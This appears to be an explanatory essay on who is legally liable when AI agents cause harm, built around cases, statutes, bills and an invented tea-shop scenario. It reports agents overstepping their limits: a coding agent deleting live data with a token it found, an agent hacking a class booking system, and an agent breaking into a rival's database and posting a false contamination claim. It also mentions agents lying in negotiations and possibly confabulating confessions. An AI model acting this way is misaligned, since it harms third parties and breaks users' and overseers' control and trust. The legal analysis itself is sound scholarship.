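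AB 316, objective standards and Kolt's test all assume that the victim can find someone to sue. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan challenges this assumption in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years the law has given legal personality to nonhuman entities such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in that role.

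Anonymity weakens incentives in the same way as poverty. If the victim has only a one-in-five chance of identifying the company, neglect costs it an expected $2,000, even under strict liability. Supervision costs it $2,600, which is the $2,000 fee plus a fifth of the $3,000 in expected harm that remains. The company will supervise only if the chance of identification is above about 29%. Kolt discusses proposals to give agents identifiers and log what they do, which would raise that chance. They would work best for agents that run on a large company's servers, since someone who runs an agent on a private computer, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, could leave the identifier out.

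## Control divided among developers, deployers and users

The people behind an agent usually control different things, so identifying them does not settle how much each should pay. The company that trains the model shapes its dispositions, such as how readily it takes a drastic step without asking. Another company may turn the model into an agent by writing standing instructions, connecting tools and deciding which steps need a person's approval. The user sets the task and often supplies passwords and files. Any of them can impose a spending limit, as can the bank behind the agent's payment card. Whoever hosts the agent usually keeps the most complete log. The user can stop the agent by closing the program, the model company by refusing further requests, and an outside service by canceling the agent's login.

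Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds cloud providers to developers, deployers and users, noting that it is especially hard to decide who should pay when a company's agent uses a freely downloadable model on a cloud provider's computers. Courts will overlook most of the people who could have prevented the harm if they look for the one party in control, and will include nearly all of them if they count any degree of control.

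### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS lost its database on April 24, 2026, and two of the companies involved have published accounts. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when a login credential failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume, which contained the live data. It did this with a single request to Railway, using an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses.

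The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and helped its clients rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

| Condition of the loss | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| The model tried to fix a login problem by deleting storage | Anthropic through training, Cursor through its standing instructions |
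| The agent could send a destructive request without approval | Cursor, and PocketOS as far as it could change the settings |
| The agent could find the token | PocketOS, which had left it in a file |
| The token worked for the whole account | Railway, which designed the tokens, and PocketOS, which created this one |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately | Railway |
| The backups became unavailable too | Railway, and PocketOS, which had no recent copy elsewhere |

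Changing any one of these conditions would probably have prevented the loss or made it much smaller, so asking what caused it does not single out one culprit. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision", which describes only the first row.

Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. He says every Railway token gave access to everything and nothing had warned him. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits the website did not make this option obvious. They may both be right. A token limited to staging would have protected the live data, but Crane wanted to manage web addresses, presumably those of the live service. A token limited to the live environment could apparently still have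 deleted the live volume.

It is also not clear that the agent broke explicit safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced what he calls a confession, which quoted a rule against destructive git commands. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, so the rule did not literally cover a request to Railway, although its purpose plainly did. The agent also wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That statement is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not the explanation is true.

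Nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds the deletion took, so only precautions taken earlier could have helped. Railway probably had the easiest one available. Its website already held deletions for 48 hours in case the customer had made a mistake, but its programming interface carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface, which will protect customers from careless employees as well as from agents. Yet Railway was not a developer, deployer or user of the agent, so a rule that covered only those three roles would not apply to it.

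PocketOS could have stored the token more safely, but its clients had no control over any of this. They would still find it hard to sue the technology companies, because their contracts were with PocketOS and American courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness.

Contracts can also move losses between the companies. Future of Life Institute (2026), a group campaigning for strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. If that is right, contracts can separate liability from control even when the law assigns liability to the company with control.

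### Control after the sale

A manufacturer traditionally lost control of a product when it left the factory, but a software company can change its product every week. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) takes account of this. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. A company that supplies a model for someone else's agent can be liable as a component manufacturer.

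The directive defines "manufacturer's control" in two parts. A manufacturer has control if it supplies an update, integrates a component or modifies the product, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, either itself or through another company, even if it never does, just as an employer's right to control counts even when unused.

This definition limits a common defence. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under the directive, it cannot use this defence if the defect came from software or an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a model company's update made a home-help agent more likely to leave the oven on, the company could not defend itself by showing that the original version was safe.

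The directive would not have helped PocketOS or its clients, because only natural persons can claim and it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. It would not help Shambaugh either, since damage to reputation is outside its scope. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exemption might cover OpenClaw.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An agent already on sale by then stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product. Member states must pass implementing laws by the same date, but Germany's cabinet approved its bill only in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a victim generally cannot enforce the directive against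 a private company.

### Self-driving cars and levels of autonomy

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves some responsibility from the driver to a company. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity must take responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be convicted of offences such as speeding. This immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and gives them enough time to do so. The government aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

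Under a separate 2018 statute, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes extending this approach to AI agents. It divides them into five levels according to how general their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and what outside tools they can access. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains largely liable. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to shift to developers and integrators. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and developers and providers bear more of the liability. Interface would also require logs and suggests insurance that pays victims before fault is settled.

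The British Act protects the driver when the car speeds, but it does not make the company guilty of speeding instead. The brief therefore overstates the law when it says that the manufacturer or software developer is directly liable for offences resulting from the way the car drives. A regulator can fine the company, order it to make changes or withdraw the authorisation, but the company commits a crime mainly if it withholds or misstates safety information. So even under this model, no one is criminally guilty of some dangerous driving.

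A car passenger chooses the destination, which seldom makes the journey more dangerous, but an agent's user may choose the goal, the tools and the passwords, and can often switch off requests for approval. If liability moved to the developer as autonomy increased, the user could avoid it by choosing a more autonomous setting. The same incentive makes loose instructions attractive. British drivers cannot avoid liability this way with an unauthorised car, because their immunity depends on government approval of its self-driving feature. Nobody currently approves AI agents in this way.

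The Act requires an authorised car to meet a standard based on careful and competent human drivers. It would be much harder to set one standard for an agent that both writes code and negotiates with suppliers. Interface puts everyone who builds or supplies an agent into the broad category of "developer", so in the PocketOS case its levels would not help a court divide responsibility between Anthropic and Cursor.

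The levels could still serve as evidence of what a user could reasonably have done. Interface suggests using them to assess reasonable care, which is more defensible than transferring liability automatically.

### Suppliers that take over a decision

An American employment case has added a software vendor as a responsible party without releasing the employers that use its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and had been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination.

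In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed a discrimination claim against Workday to proceed on the theory that it was an agent of the employers that used its hiring software. Federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include an employer's agent, and these employers had allegedly handed over to Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants. Workday had argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. Lin found it irrelevant that software did the rejecting, but she distinguished Workday from the supplier of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates, because that supplier takes over no part of the decision.

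The "agent" is Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages, so the case does not raise the difficulties of treating software as an agent. The employers can still be liable. The test depends on which job the company took over, whether or not the employer controlled how it did that job. A loose instruction to "find the best candidates" would therefore strengthen the claim against Workday.

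Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Her May 2025 order let age discrimination claims proceed as a group without deciding whether Workday had discriminated. AI Standard of Care's *Agentic AI Liability* therefore overstates the case by treating it as establishing that AI suppliers can be directly liable for discriminatory decisions. Lin's reasoning also depends on the wording of employment statutes. Cursor took over part of a programmer's job at PocketOS, but no comparable statute covers careless programming.

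### Operational Agency

*Operational Agency*, which argues that *respondeat superior* fails for AI systems, also proposes a way to trace responsibility through several parties. It uses the observable features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the system as a legal person:

1. **Goal-directedness** stands in for intent. A court examines what the system was working towards when it caused the harm.
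2. **Predictive processing** stands in for foresight. The court examines what consequences the system could anticipate.
3. **Safety architecture** stands in for the standard of care. The court examines the limits and checks on the system.

The court then draws a causal graph that includes these features and the interactions among the people, companies and AI systems involved. It uses the graph to trace the harm back to human choices and divide culpability among the developer, anyone who fine-tuned the model, the deployer and the user. The article applies the method to problems including a self-driving car collision, biased hiring and price-fixing by algorithms.

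In a hypothetical case from the article, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a comprehensive report on market trends. CreatorBot designs and launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted and proprietary material. The article argues that the usual claims would fail. The user's request was too general to count as an act of copying or to show knowledge of any particular infringement, and the user could not supervise what the agents did. The developer could reply that CreatorBot is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

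The point about supervision is doubtful if the user could have restricted or stopped CreatorBot. But suppose a court accepted the rest, and the logs showed CreatorBot listing "get paid reports without subscribing" as a subgoal and noting that the publishers prohibited copying. Those entries would be evidence of goal-directedness and predictive processing. If nothing checked what the ScraperBots downloaded, that would count against the safety architecture.

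The graph would link the user to CreatorBot, CreatorBot to the ScraperBots, and the ScraperBots to the publishers. It would also include links from the developer that left out the check and from the deployer that allowed CreatorBot to launch subagents. On these facts, the developer and the deployer look more culpable than the user. The user's share of the blame would be larger if the user had dismissed a warning about copying.

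The method is most convincing for safety architecture, because somebody chose the checks and a court can ask whether the choice was reasonable. The other two features are harder to connect to people. A log may show that a system predicted an infringement, but that does not mean the developer or anyone else foresaw it. Treating the log as a substitute for human intent could make someone seem guilty of a plan they never had. A graph can show that the developer and the deployer both contributed, but a judge or jury would still have to decide whether to divide the damages equally or 80 to 20.

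### Agents that instruct other agents

Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that people debating AI liability assume a simple chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. Srinivasan believes that California's AB 316 is built on this assumption, and that policymakers should require systems for tracing agents' actions before courts have to improvise.

For assigning blame, the number of agents matters less than the number of companies behind them. The intrusion into Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents, but OpenAI was running all of them. The ScraperBots may also have run on the same account as CreatorBot, in which case their actions trace back to the same user and deployer. Working out what each agent did takes a lot of effort, but it would be unnecessary under a rule that held the deployer liable for everything done on the account.

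Liability is harder to assign when agents from different companies deal with each other. Suppose a user asks a travel agent program to plan a trip, and it passes the visa application to another company's agent, which submits a false statement. The visa company resembles an independent contractor, and the victim or the user may be able to sue it. But the user never chose that company and may not know it was involved. A human agent who appoints a subagent is normally responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A travel program cannot take on that responsibility, so the company that runs it would have to.

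Restrictions can also get lost in handovers without anyone deciding to drop them. If each handover had a 5% chance of omitting the instruction "use only true information", the instruction would survive five handovers only about 77% of the time. A useful record would therefore show who sent each instruction, on whose behalf and with what limits. A stop order would also have to reach agents that had since obtained their own logins.

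*Operational Agency* describes how Roman law limited a master's liability when he gave a slave a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but for others the slave made while managing the fund, he owed no more than the fund was worth. A user could similarly give an agent a $500 budget and owe no more than that for its unauthorised purchases. This rule would be easy to apply, and sellers would know their risk if they could see the limit. But users could owe less by giving loose instructions than by giving precise ones. The rule also suits contracts better than harm to outsiders such as Shambaugh, who never agreed to deal with an agent that had a small budget.

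### Joint liability and proportional shares

When several parties are liable for the same harm and one of them cannot pay, the amount the victim can recover depends on the liability rule. Under proportional liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one party, which can then try to recover the others' shares from them.

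If an agent causes a $90,000 loss and a court assigns 20% of the responsibility to the developer, 50% to the deployer and 30% to the user, their shares are $18,000, $45,000 and $27,000.

| Who can pay | Victim receives under proportional liability | Victim receives under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Developer and user | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Developer only | $18,000 | $90,000 |

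If the deployer is bankrupt, a court might divide its share between the developer and the user in proportion to their responsibility. The developer would then bear $36,000 and the user $54,000. If the user is also untraceable, the developer bears the full $90,000 although it was only 20% responsible.

Joint and several liability may seem unfair to the developer, but proportional liability would leave $72,000 of the loss with a victim who had no responsibility for it. Joint and several liability also gives a developer a reason to check who deploys its model and whether those deployers are insured. However, a developer might refuse to supply small companies, or might charge careful deployers for the failures of careless ones. Proportional liability makes more sense where every party can pay or must carry insurance.

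Many American states have limited or abolished joint and several liability. California keeps it for economic losses but generally not for pain and suffering. The EU directive requires it when several companies are liable for the same damage. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover damages from a small software company whose component it uses. Such an agreement does not reduce what the victim can claim.

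### Liability bills in Congress

American politicians disagree about whether existing rules are enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new regulations, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable was the best guarantee of safety. But legal experts doubt that current law makes creators liable. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear in late September whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November election.

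Three narrower proposals concern liability. None of them had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Developer | Deployer or user |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Liable under product liability rules, including for defective design and failure to warn | Deployer liable for unauthorised modification or misuse |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in September 2026 | Liable for hacking if it lacked reasonable safeguards | User liable for reckless deployment |
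| CLAIM Act, a draft released in October 2026 | Liable for harm even if it took reasonable care | Main proposal concerns developers |

According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a deployer sued under the AI LEAD Act could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and able to pay. Victims would then rely on the deployer mainly when the developer is bankrupt or cannot be found. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act* also has a section on "unconscionable liability limitations", which targets the kind of contract terms that the Future of Life Institute objects to.

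The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, would amend the federal hacking statute. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as covering reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. A Taiwanese report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), gives a stricter standard for developers, who would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that their agent could hack. This is close to the knowledge standard for military commanders and would be unusually harsh for a crime that currently requires intent. Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

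Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The Act could help people like PocketOS's clients, who have no contract with the developer, but only if it covers financial losses. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability for the new Congress in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

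Rossini (2026) concludes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security, December 2) that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Developers are often the furthest from the victim. They can usually say that another company chose the tools and a customer set the task, and hacking law requires an intent they seldom have. Paul Ohm told the Senate that ordinary tort law is flexible enough to help, but he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability themselves if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove that a developer was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its model, and the industry has not yet settled on what reasonable care involves.

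Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI disrupts tort law less than people assume. Anat Lior, who in 2020 put primary liability on whoever was in charge of an AI system, now says that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear it. Lior also told Axios that a court can sometimes infer fault without understanding how a system works, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Fault is easier to infer in driving than in most of what agents do, because every driver knows what a red light means.

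An incident in Australia shows how the choice of rule affects who could be liable. According to Axios, a man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, so he asked an agent to get him one. It allegedly did so by hacking the booking software and cancelling another person's place. In the United States, the man would probably not have committed a crime, because he neither requested nor expected a hack. The Hawley and Murphy bill would probably not apply to him either, since asking for a place in a full class is hardly reckless, but it could make the developer liable if the agent lacked reasonable safeguards. Under the CLAIM Act, the developer could be liable even with reasonable safeguards.

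## The four tests applied to one case

The following case is invented. Dana owns a small loose-leaf tea shop, and a rival across town has been taking her customers. She has an AI agent that can use the shop's email account, browse the web and publish on the shop's website. On Thursday evening she tells it to win back the lost customers by Friday.

During the night, the agent finds a password to the rival's customer database in an old email from a supplier. It logs in, copies 1,400 addresses and emails a discount code to all of them. It also posts a false claim on Dana's website that the rival's tea is contaminated with pesticide. By the time the rival phones on Friday morning, it has lost several large orders. Dana deletes the post and switches the agent off.

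The case has three versions, which differ in what happened beforehand. In the dictated version, Dana gives the agent the password, tells it to log in and copy the addresses, and writes the sentence about pesticide herself, knowing it is untrue. In the goal-only version, she types "win back the customers we lost to them by Friday" and goes to bed. In the warned version, she types the same thing, but a week earlier an employee had told her that the agent had logged in to a supplier's website with a password it had found. She did not switch the agent off after that warning, although she could have.

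The intrusion and the false statement need separate verdicts, partly because the employee's warning was about passwords and had nothing to do with lying.

### Twelve verdicts

The table shows whether each test would make Dana responsible, leaving aside any share of responsibility the developer has. P marks a verdict that would change if the law treated the agent as a person, and J marks one that depends on the jurisdiction. Command responsibility covers only international crimes, so its row shows the verdict if it also covered ordinary wrongs.

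| Test | Dictated | Goal only | Warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Intrusion: no answer, because it is not expression. Statement: yes, Dana chose the words | Intrusion: no answer. Statement: no, Dana supplied only a goal (J) | Intrusion: no answer. Statement: no, the warning added no words (J) |
| Vicarious liability | Both: no, because the agent cannot commit a wrong (P) | Both: no, for the same reason, although the agent was doing its job (P) | Both: no, for the same reason, and a warning is not needed for liability without fault (P) |
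| Instrument rule | Intrusion: yes, Dana intended it. Statement: yes, she knew it was false | Intrusion: no, she did not intend or expect it. Statement: yes, if the claim does not require knowledge that it was false (J) | Intrusion: probably not, because hacking laws usually require more than recklessness (J). Statement: as for goal only (J) |
| Command responsibility | Both: no, because the agent cannot commit a crime (P) | Both: no, because Dana had no warning | Intrusion: no, because the agent cannot commit a crime (P). Statement: no, because Dana had no warning of false claims |

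### The intrusion

Blame is easy to assign in the dictated version because Dana meant the agent to break in. It makes no difference if she was asleep when it did. Under a Utah statute in force since May 2024, people are responsible if they use generative AI to commit a crime or intentionally prompt it to commit one, according to StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024). The section just before it in the criminal code, published by the Utah Legislature, covers drones and requires that the person controlled the drone at the time of the offence. That requirement would work badly for AI agents, since a user can plan every detail of a crime and be away from any computer when it happens.

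Dana's instructions would probably still be in the agent's log. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites the *New York Times* copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI as a sign that courts can order such records to be preserved.

In the goal-only version, Dana wanted something lawful and did not expect a break-in, so she is not guilty of hacking. A civil claim under the federal hacking statute would also fail, because it requires intentional access. The rival might do better by arguing that the customer list was a trade secret. American law covers people who acquire a secret with reason to know that someone obtained it improperly. Dana had no reason to know this on Thursday night, but she does after the phone call, so she should not keep the addresses.

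If a human employee had broken in, Dana would probably be vicariously liable. In the Restatement's words, the employee would have been "performing work assigned by the employer", because copying a rival's customer list is a way to win customers back, even if an unlawful one. Gervais and Nay suggest that an AI agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it works under, could define the scope of its employment. Under a broad prompt, everything the agent did to serve the goal would fall within that scope. An Alibaba agent mentioned in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* is a better example of a frolic, because it began mining cryptocurrency during training, which was neither part of its task nor necessary for it.

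The claim against Dana fails anyway, because software cannot commit the wrong she would be liable for. The result is probably the same in England. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on AI harms in January 2026. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the draft starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law.

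In the version where Dana was warned, the result depends on how much she learned from the warning. If she learned that the agent used a found password whenever it reached a login page, she could be almost certain that it would do so again. Coco notes a proposal, made for international crimes, that courts could infer intent when a user is "practically" or "virtually" certain of the unlawful result. If she learned that the agent had done it once in 50 tasks, she was at most reckless, which falls short of the intent or knowledge that most hacking laws require. She might also have a defence if she had told the agent to stop using found passwords and reasonably believed that it would obey.

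Coco also describes liability for an omission, where a user realises what an AI system is doing, has a duty to stop it and deliberately does not. Dana would not be liable on this basis on these facts, because she knew about the agent's habits but not that it was inside the rival's database. If a phone alert about the intrusion had woken her at 2 a.m. and she had gone back to sleep, her case would be much closer to that of the squatter who left his mattress burning.

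Even an owner who receives no warning may find it harder to plead ignorance as evidence about agents accumulates. Gervais and Nay had an agent build a web server, and it succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the obstacles were mild. Facing all four, it stopped patching the original approach and invented a new one. A locked database is the same kind of obstacle. Gervais and Nay expect courts to reserve negligence for risks that nobody has yet documented and to treat more deployments in high-risk fields as reckless. But a tea shop's marketing is hardly a high-risk field, and tests on other people's agents are much weaker evidence of what Dana knew than a report about her own agent.

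Two proposals would change the verdict on the warned version. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would cover users who deploy agents recklessly. The proposal from the *AI Crime* project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law would allow punishment of people who delegate carelessly, as Dana did by continuing to use the agent without restrictions.

Under command responsibility, Dana would meet nearly every requirement in the warned version. She could have switched the agent off, she knew about its use of passwords and she did nothing. People might disagree about whether one report "clearly indicated" a future break-in, as the civilian standard requires. The remaining obstacle is that the agent cannot commit a crime. In the goal-only version, Dana would not meet the test even without that obstacle, because she had no information to ignore.

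### The false statement

In the dictated version, Dana wrote the false sentence, published it and knew it was false, so she would lose under almost any legal claim the rival might bring.

In the goal-only version, the American authorship test gives the opposite answer, because "win back the customers" is only an idea. When a computer-generated work has no human author, British copyright law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author. Dana has a fair claim to be that person because she set the agent to work and gave it a website, so under British law she might own the copyright in the paragraph it wrote.

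Authorship does not settle who has to pay the rival. The post appeared on the shop's own website, where readers would take it as the shop's statement, so a court that treats the agent as a tool would regard Dana as the publisher. English law seems to support the same result. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a business cannot avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced false information. The Taskforce's final statement does not bind the courts. According to the summary of the Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the statement also covers only non-deliberate harms, so it would not apply to the dictated version.

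Being the publisher is not always enough to make Dana liable, because different claims require different states of mind. In the United States, the rival could bring at least three:

| Claim | State of mind required | Goal-only result |
|---|---|---|
| False advertising under federal law | None | Dana is probably liable |
| Defamation, if the post implies that the rival knowingly sells tainted tea | Usually at least carelessness | Dana may be liable for letting the agent publish unread |
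| Trade libel, a false statement about goods | Usually knowledge that it is false, or reckless disregard of the truth | Dana is probably not liable |

The rival would also have to show that the post caused a loss, which the cancelled orders would help prove. England's equivalent of trade libel requires malice, so that claim would probably fail too.

An employee's false statement would make Dana vicariously liable more easily. Gervais and Nay note that agency law generally holds principals liable for misrepresentations within an agent's authority. Lying is also a predictable tactic for an agent with a goal to reach, as in their simulated negotiations. But the claim over the false statement fails for the same reason as the claim over the intrusion.

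The warning has little bearing on Dana's blame for the false statement. Knowing that the agent had misused a password gave her some reason to watch it more closely, and the rival could use that to argue that she was careless. But she did not learn from the warning that the agent invented facts, so it does not show that she knew about the lie or disregarded the truth. Judging the whole night as a single incident would let the warning about passwords count as a warning about defamation too.

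### What each test measures

The verdicts differ because the tests measure different things, and measure them at different times.

| Test | What it measures | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Who determined the words | When the text takes shape |
| Vicarious liability | Who has the right to direct the work | While the working relationship lasts |
| Instrument rule | Who used the tool, and for many claims what they intended or knew | Mainly when the user starts the tool |
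| Command responsibility | Who knew enough to act and had the power to stop or punish the harm | Just before the harm, during it and afterwards |

If Dana gives a looser instruction, the verdict on authorship changes because she no longer chooses the words. The verdict on the intrusion under the instrument rule also changes, because she no longer intends a crime. But she can still be the publisher of the post under that rule, which holds users responsible for a tool's output even when they have said very little about what it should produce. Vicarious liability does not weaken, because a broad prompt widens the agent's job.

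A warning matters under the instrument rule and command responsibility, because both depend partly on what Dana knew. The power to stop the agent matters most under command responsibility. If Dana had been warned but had no off switch, starting the agent would be more reckless under the instrument rule, because she could not stop it afterwards. But she would have a defence under command responsibility, because she would not have effective control.

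Five of the twelve cells contain a P. In the dictated version, treating the agent as a person would change little in practice, because Dana is already responsible under the instrument rule. It would matter a great deal to the rival in the goal-only version, where Dana is not liable for the intrusion under any of the four tests. If an employee had done the same thing, the rival could have sued both the employee and Dana, so the goal-only version leaves an accountability gap.

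The rival could still sue Dana for her own negligence, but would have to show that she should have expected something like a break-in. The claim could also fail because the losses are purely financial, as they were for PocketOS's clients. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* describes a similar problem in organisations, an "enterprise responsibility gap" in which the business profits from what its AI system does but escapes liability for the harm.

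### One rule for human and machine contributions

A single rule for every field would remove the need to choose among these verdicts. In *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) suggested that the law may need to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent when nobody can separate them. In their 2026 paper on fluid agency, they develop the idea and argue more firmly that only this principle can stabilise the law.

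The paper uses "fluid agency" to mean behaviour that is stochastic, dynamic and adaptive. An agent's choices involve chance, so small differences early in a task can lead to very different results. The agent also responds to the history of its exchanges with the user and picks up preferences that the user never states. The paper's main example is a research agent whose user has often asked about comparative constitutional law, and which begins adding foreign cases to its reports without being told to. The idea of adding them could be the agent's own, or it could come from the user's earlier requests.

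Mukherjee and Chang think that such questions often have no answer. A log records inputs and outputs but not where an idea came from, and each revision may overwrite earlier contributions. A rule that requires a court to separate the contributions will either fail or need a preliminary test of whether they can be separated, which may be just as hard to apply. The rule could also treat two similar collaborations differently only because one left better records.

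They see a related problem in compensation law, which can usually be applied if the user has close control over a system or the manufacturer can foresee what it will do. An agent with fluid agency weakens both the user's control and the manufacturer's foresight. They propose "functional equivalence", which means allocating rights and responsibilities without trying to trace each contribution to a human or a machine. They present this as a practical default and do not claim that people and machines have the same moral worth.

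The principle leads to a different rule in each field:

- In copyright, the law would presume that the person who orchestrated the work is its author. That person would have to keep records and certify that a human had reviewed and approved the final version.
- In patent law, the inventor would be whoever organised the AI-assisted discovery, checked the result and put it into practice, even if the AI supplied the decisive insight.
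- For harm in high-impact or safety-critical fields, developers could be strictly liable, and organisations that deploy AI would face wider liability. Careful testing and monitoring could reduce what they owe.
- For common, less serious harms, a compensation scheme could pay victims without proof of fault, as an American programme does for vaccine injuries.

This would help victims, because a person injured by a medical agent would not have to find out whether the harmful step began with a doctor's habits, a training example or a random choice. Responsibility would depend more on who could have managed the risk in advance.

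Dana's case, however, mostly lacks the problem the principle is meant to solve. In the goal-only version, she contributed one sentence and the agent did the rest, and a log could show this quite clearly. Knowing exactly who did what does not help the rival, because the agent, which found the password and made up the contamination claim, cannot be liable.

A different version of the case would fit the paper better. Suppose Dana had spent a month chatting with the agent about her rival, once remarking that the rival's green tea "tastes of chemicals" and praising the agent's more aggressive advertisements. If the agent then turned her remark into a claim about pesticide, it would be hard to say whether the accusation was Dana's suspicion, the agent's invention or both. Treating the whole statement as Dana's would at least spare the court that inquiry. But even then, a court deciding whether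 to award damages for carelessness might not need to know where the idea began, because it could ask whether Dana should have checked the post before her agent published it.

Mukherjee and Chang's other work also makes human and machine contributions look less inseparable. The paper on fluid agency mentions the tracing method in *Operational Agency* as a more conservative alternative. It also suggests that researchers could estimate these contributions with Shapley values, a game-theory technique for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Such estimates might be good enough to divide damages even if they could never establish where an idea came from. If so, the default would apply to fewer cases than the argument for it implies.

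### Credit, compensation and punishment

The stronger objection to a single rule is that copyright, compensation and punishment have different purposes, so a rule that serves one well can be unjust when applied to another. Copyright encourages people to create and publish. Compensation moves a loss from the victim to someone with a better reason to bear it. Punishment condemns the offender and may take away their liberty.

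*Morissette v. United States* (1952), a case that Gervais and Nay discuss, shows how far the answers can differ. Joseph Morissette collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap for $84. He said he thought the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for theft because the trial court had not let the jury decide whether he intended to steal. He could still have owed the government the $84 in a civil claim, where an honest mistake about who owned the casings would generally have been no defence.

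Gervais and Nay explain this by the different function intent has in each field. In contract law, it helps distinguish binding promises from jokes and casual remarks. In criminal law, it separates degrees of blame. In tort law, it can show that someone created a risk they should have guarded against.

If the law counted everything the agent did in the goal-only version as Dana's own act, she would own the copyright in the discount email, which would do little harm. She would also have to compensate the rival, which is defensible even though she did not expect the break-in, because she chose to use the agent and stood to gain the customers. But the agent's purpose would count as hers for punishment too. Because it deliberately used a password it had no right to use, she would be guilty of hacking and could face prison for typing an instruction that any worried shopkeeper might type.

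Mukherjee and Chang do not propose this. They set out rules for copyright, patents and compensation, but none for criminal punishment. Their rules would also treat Dana differently in different fields. She was asleep when the agent published the post and could not certify that she had reviewed it, so she would not benefit from the presumption of authorship. She might still have to pay for the harm, although a tea shop is not really the kind of high-impact setting for which they suggest strict liability. If nobody could have foreseen the break-in, the rival might have to rely on a compensation scheme that does not yet exist. Functional equivalence is therefore better understood as a starting point for several rules than as a single rule.

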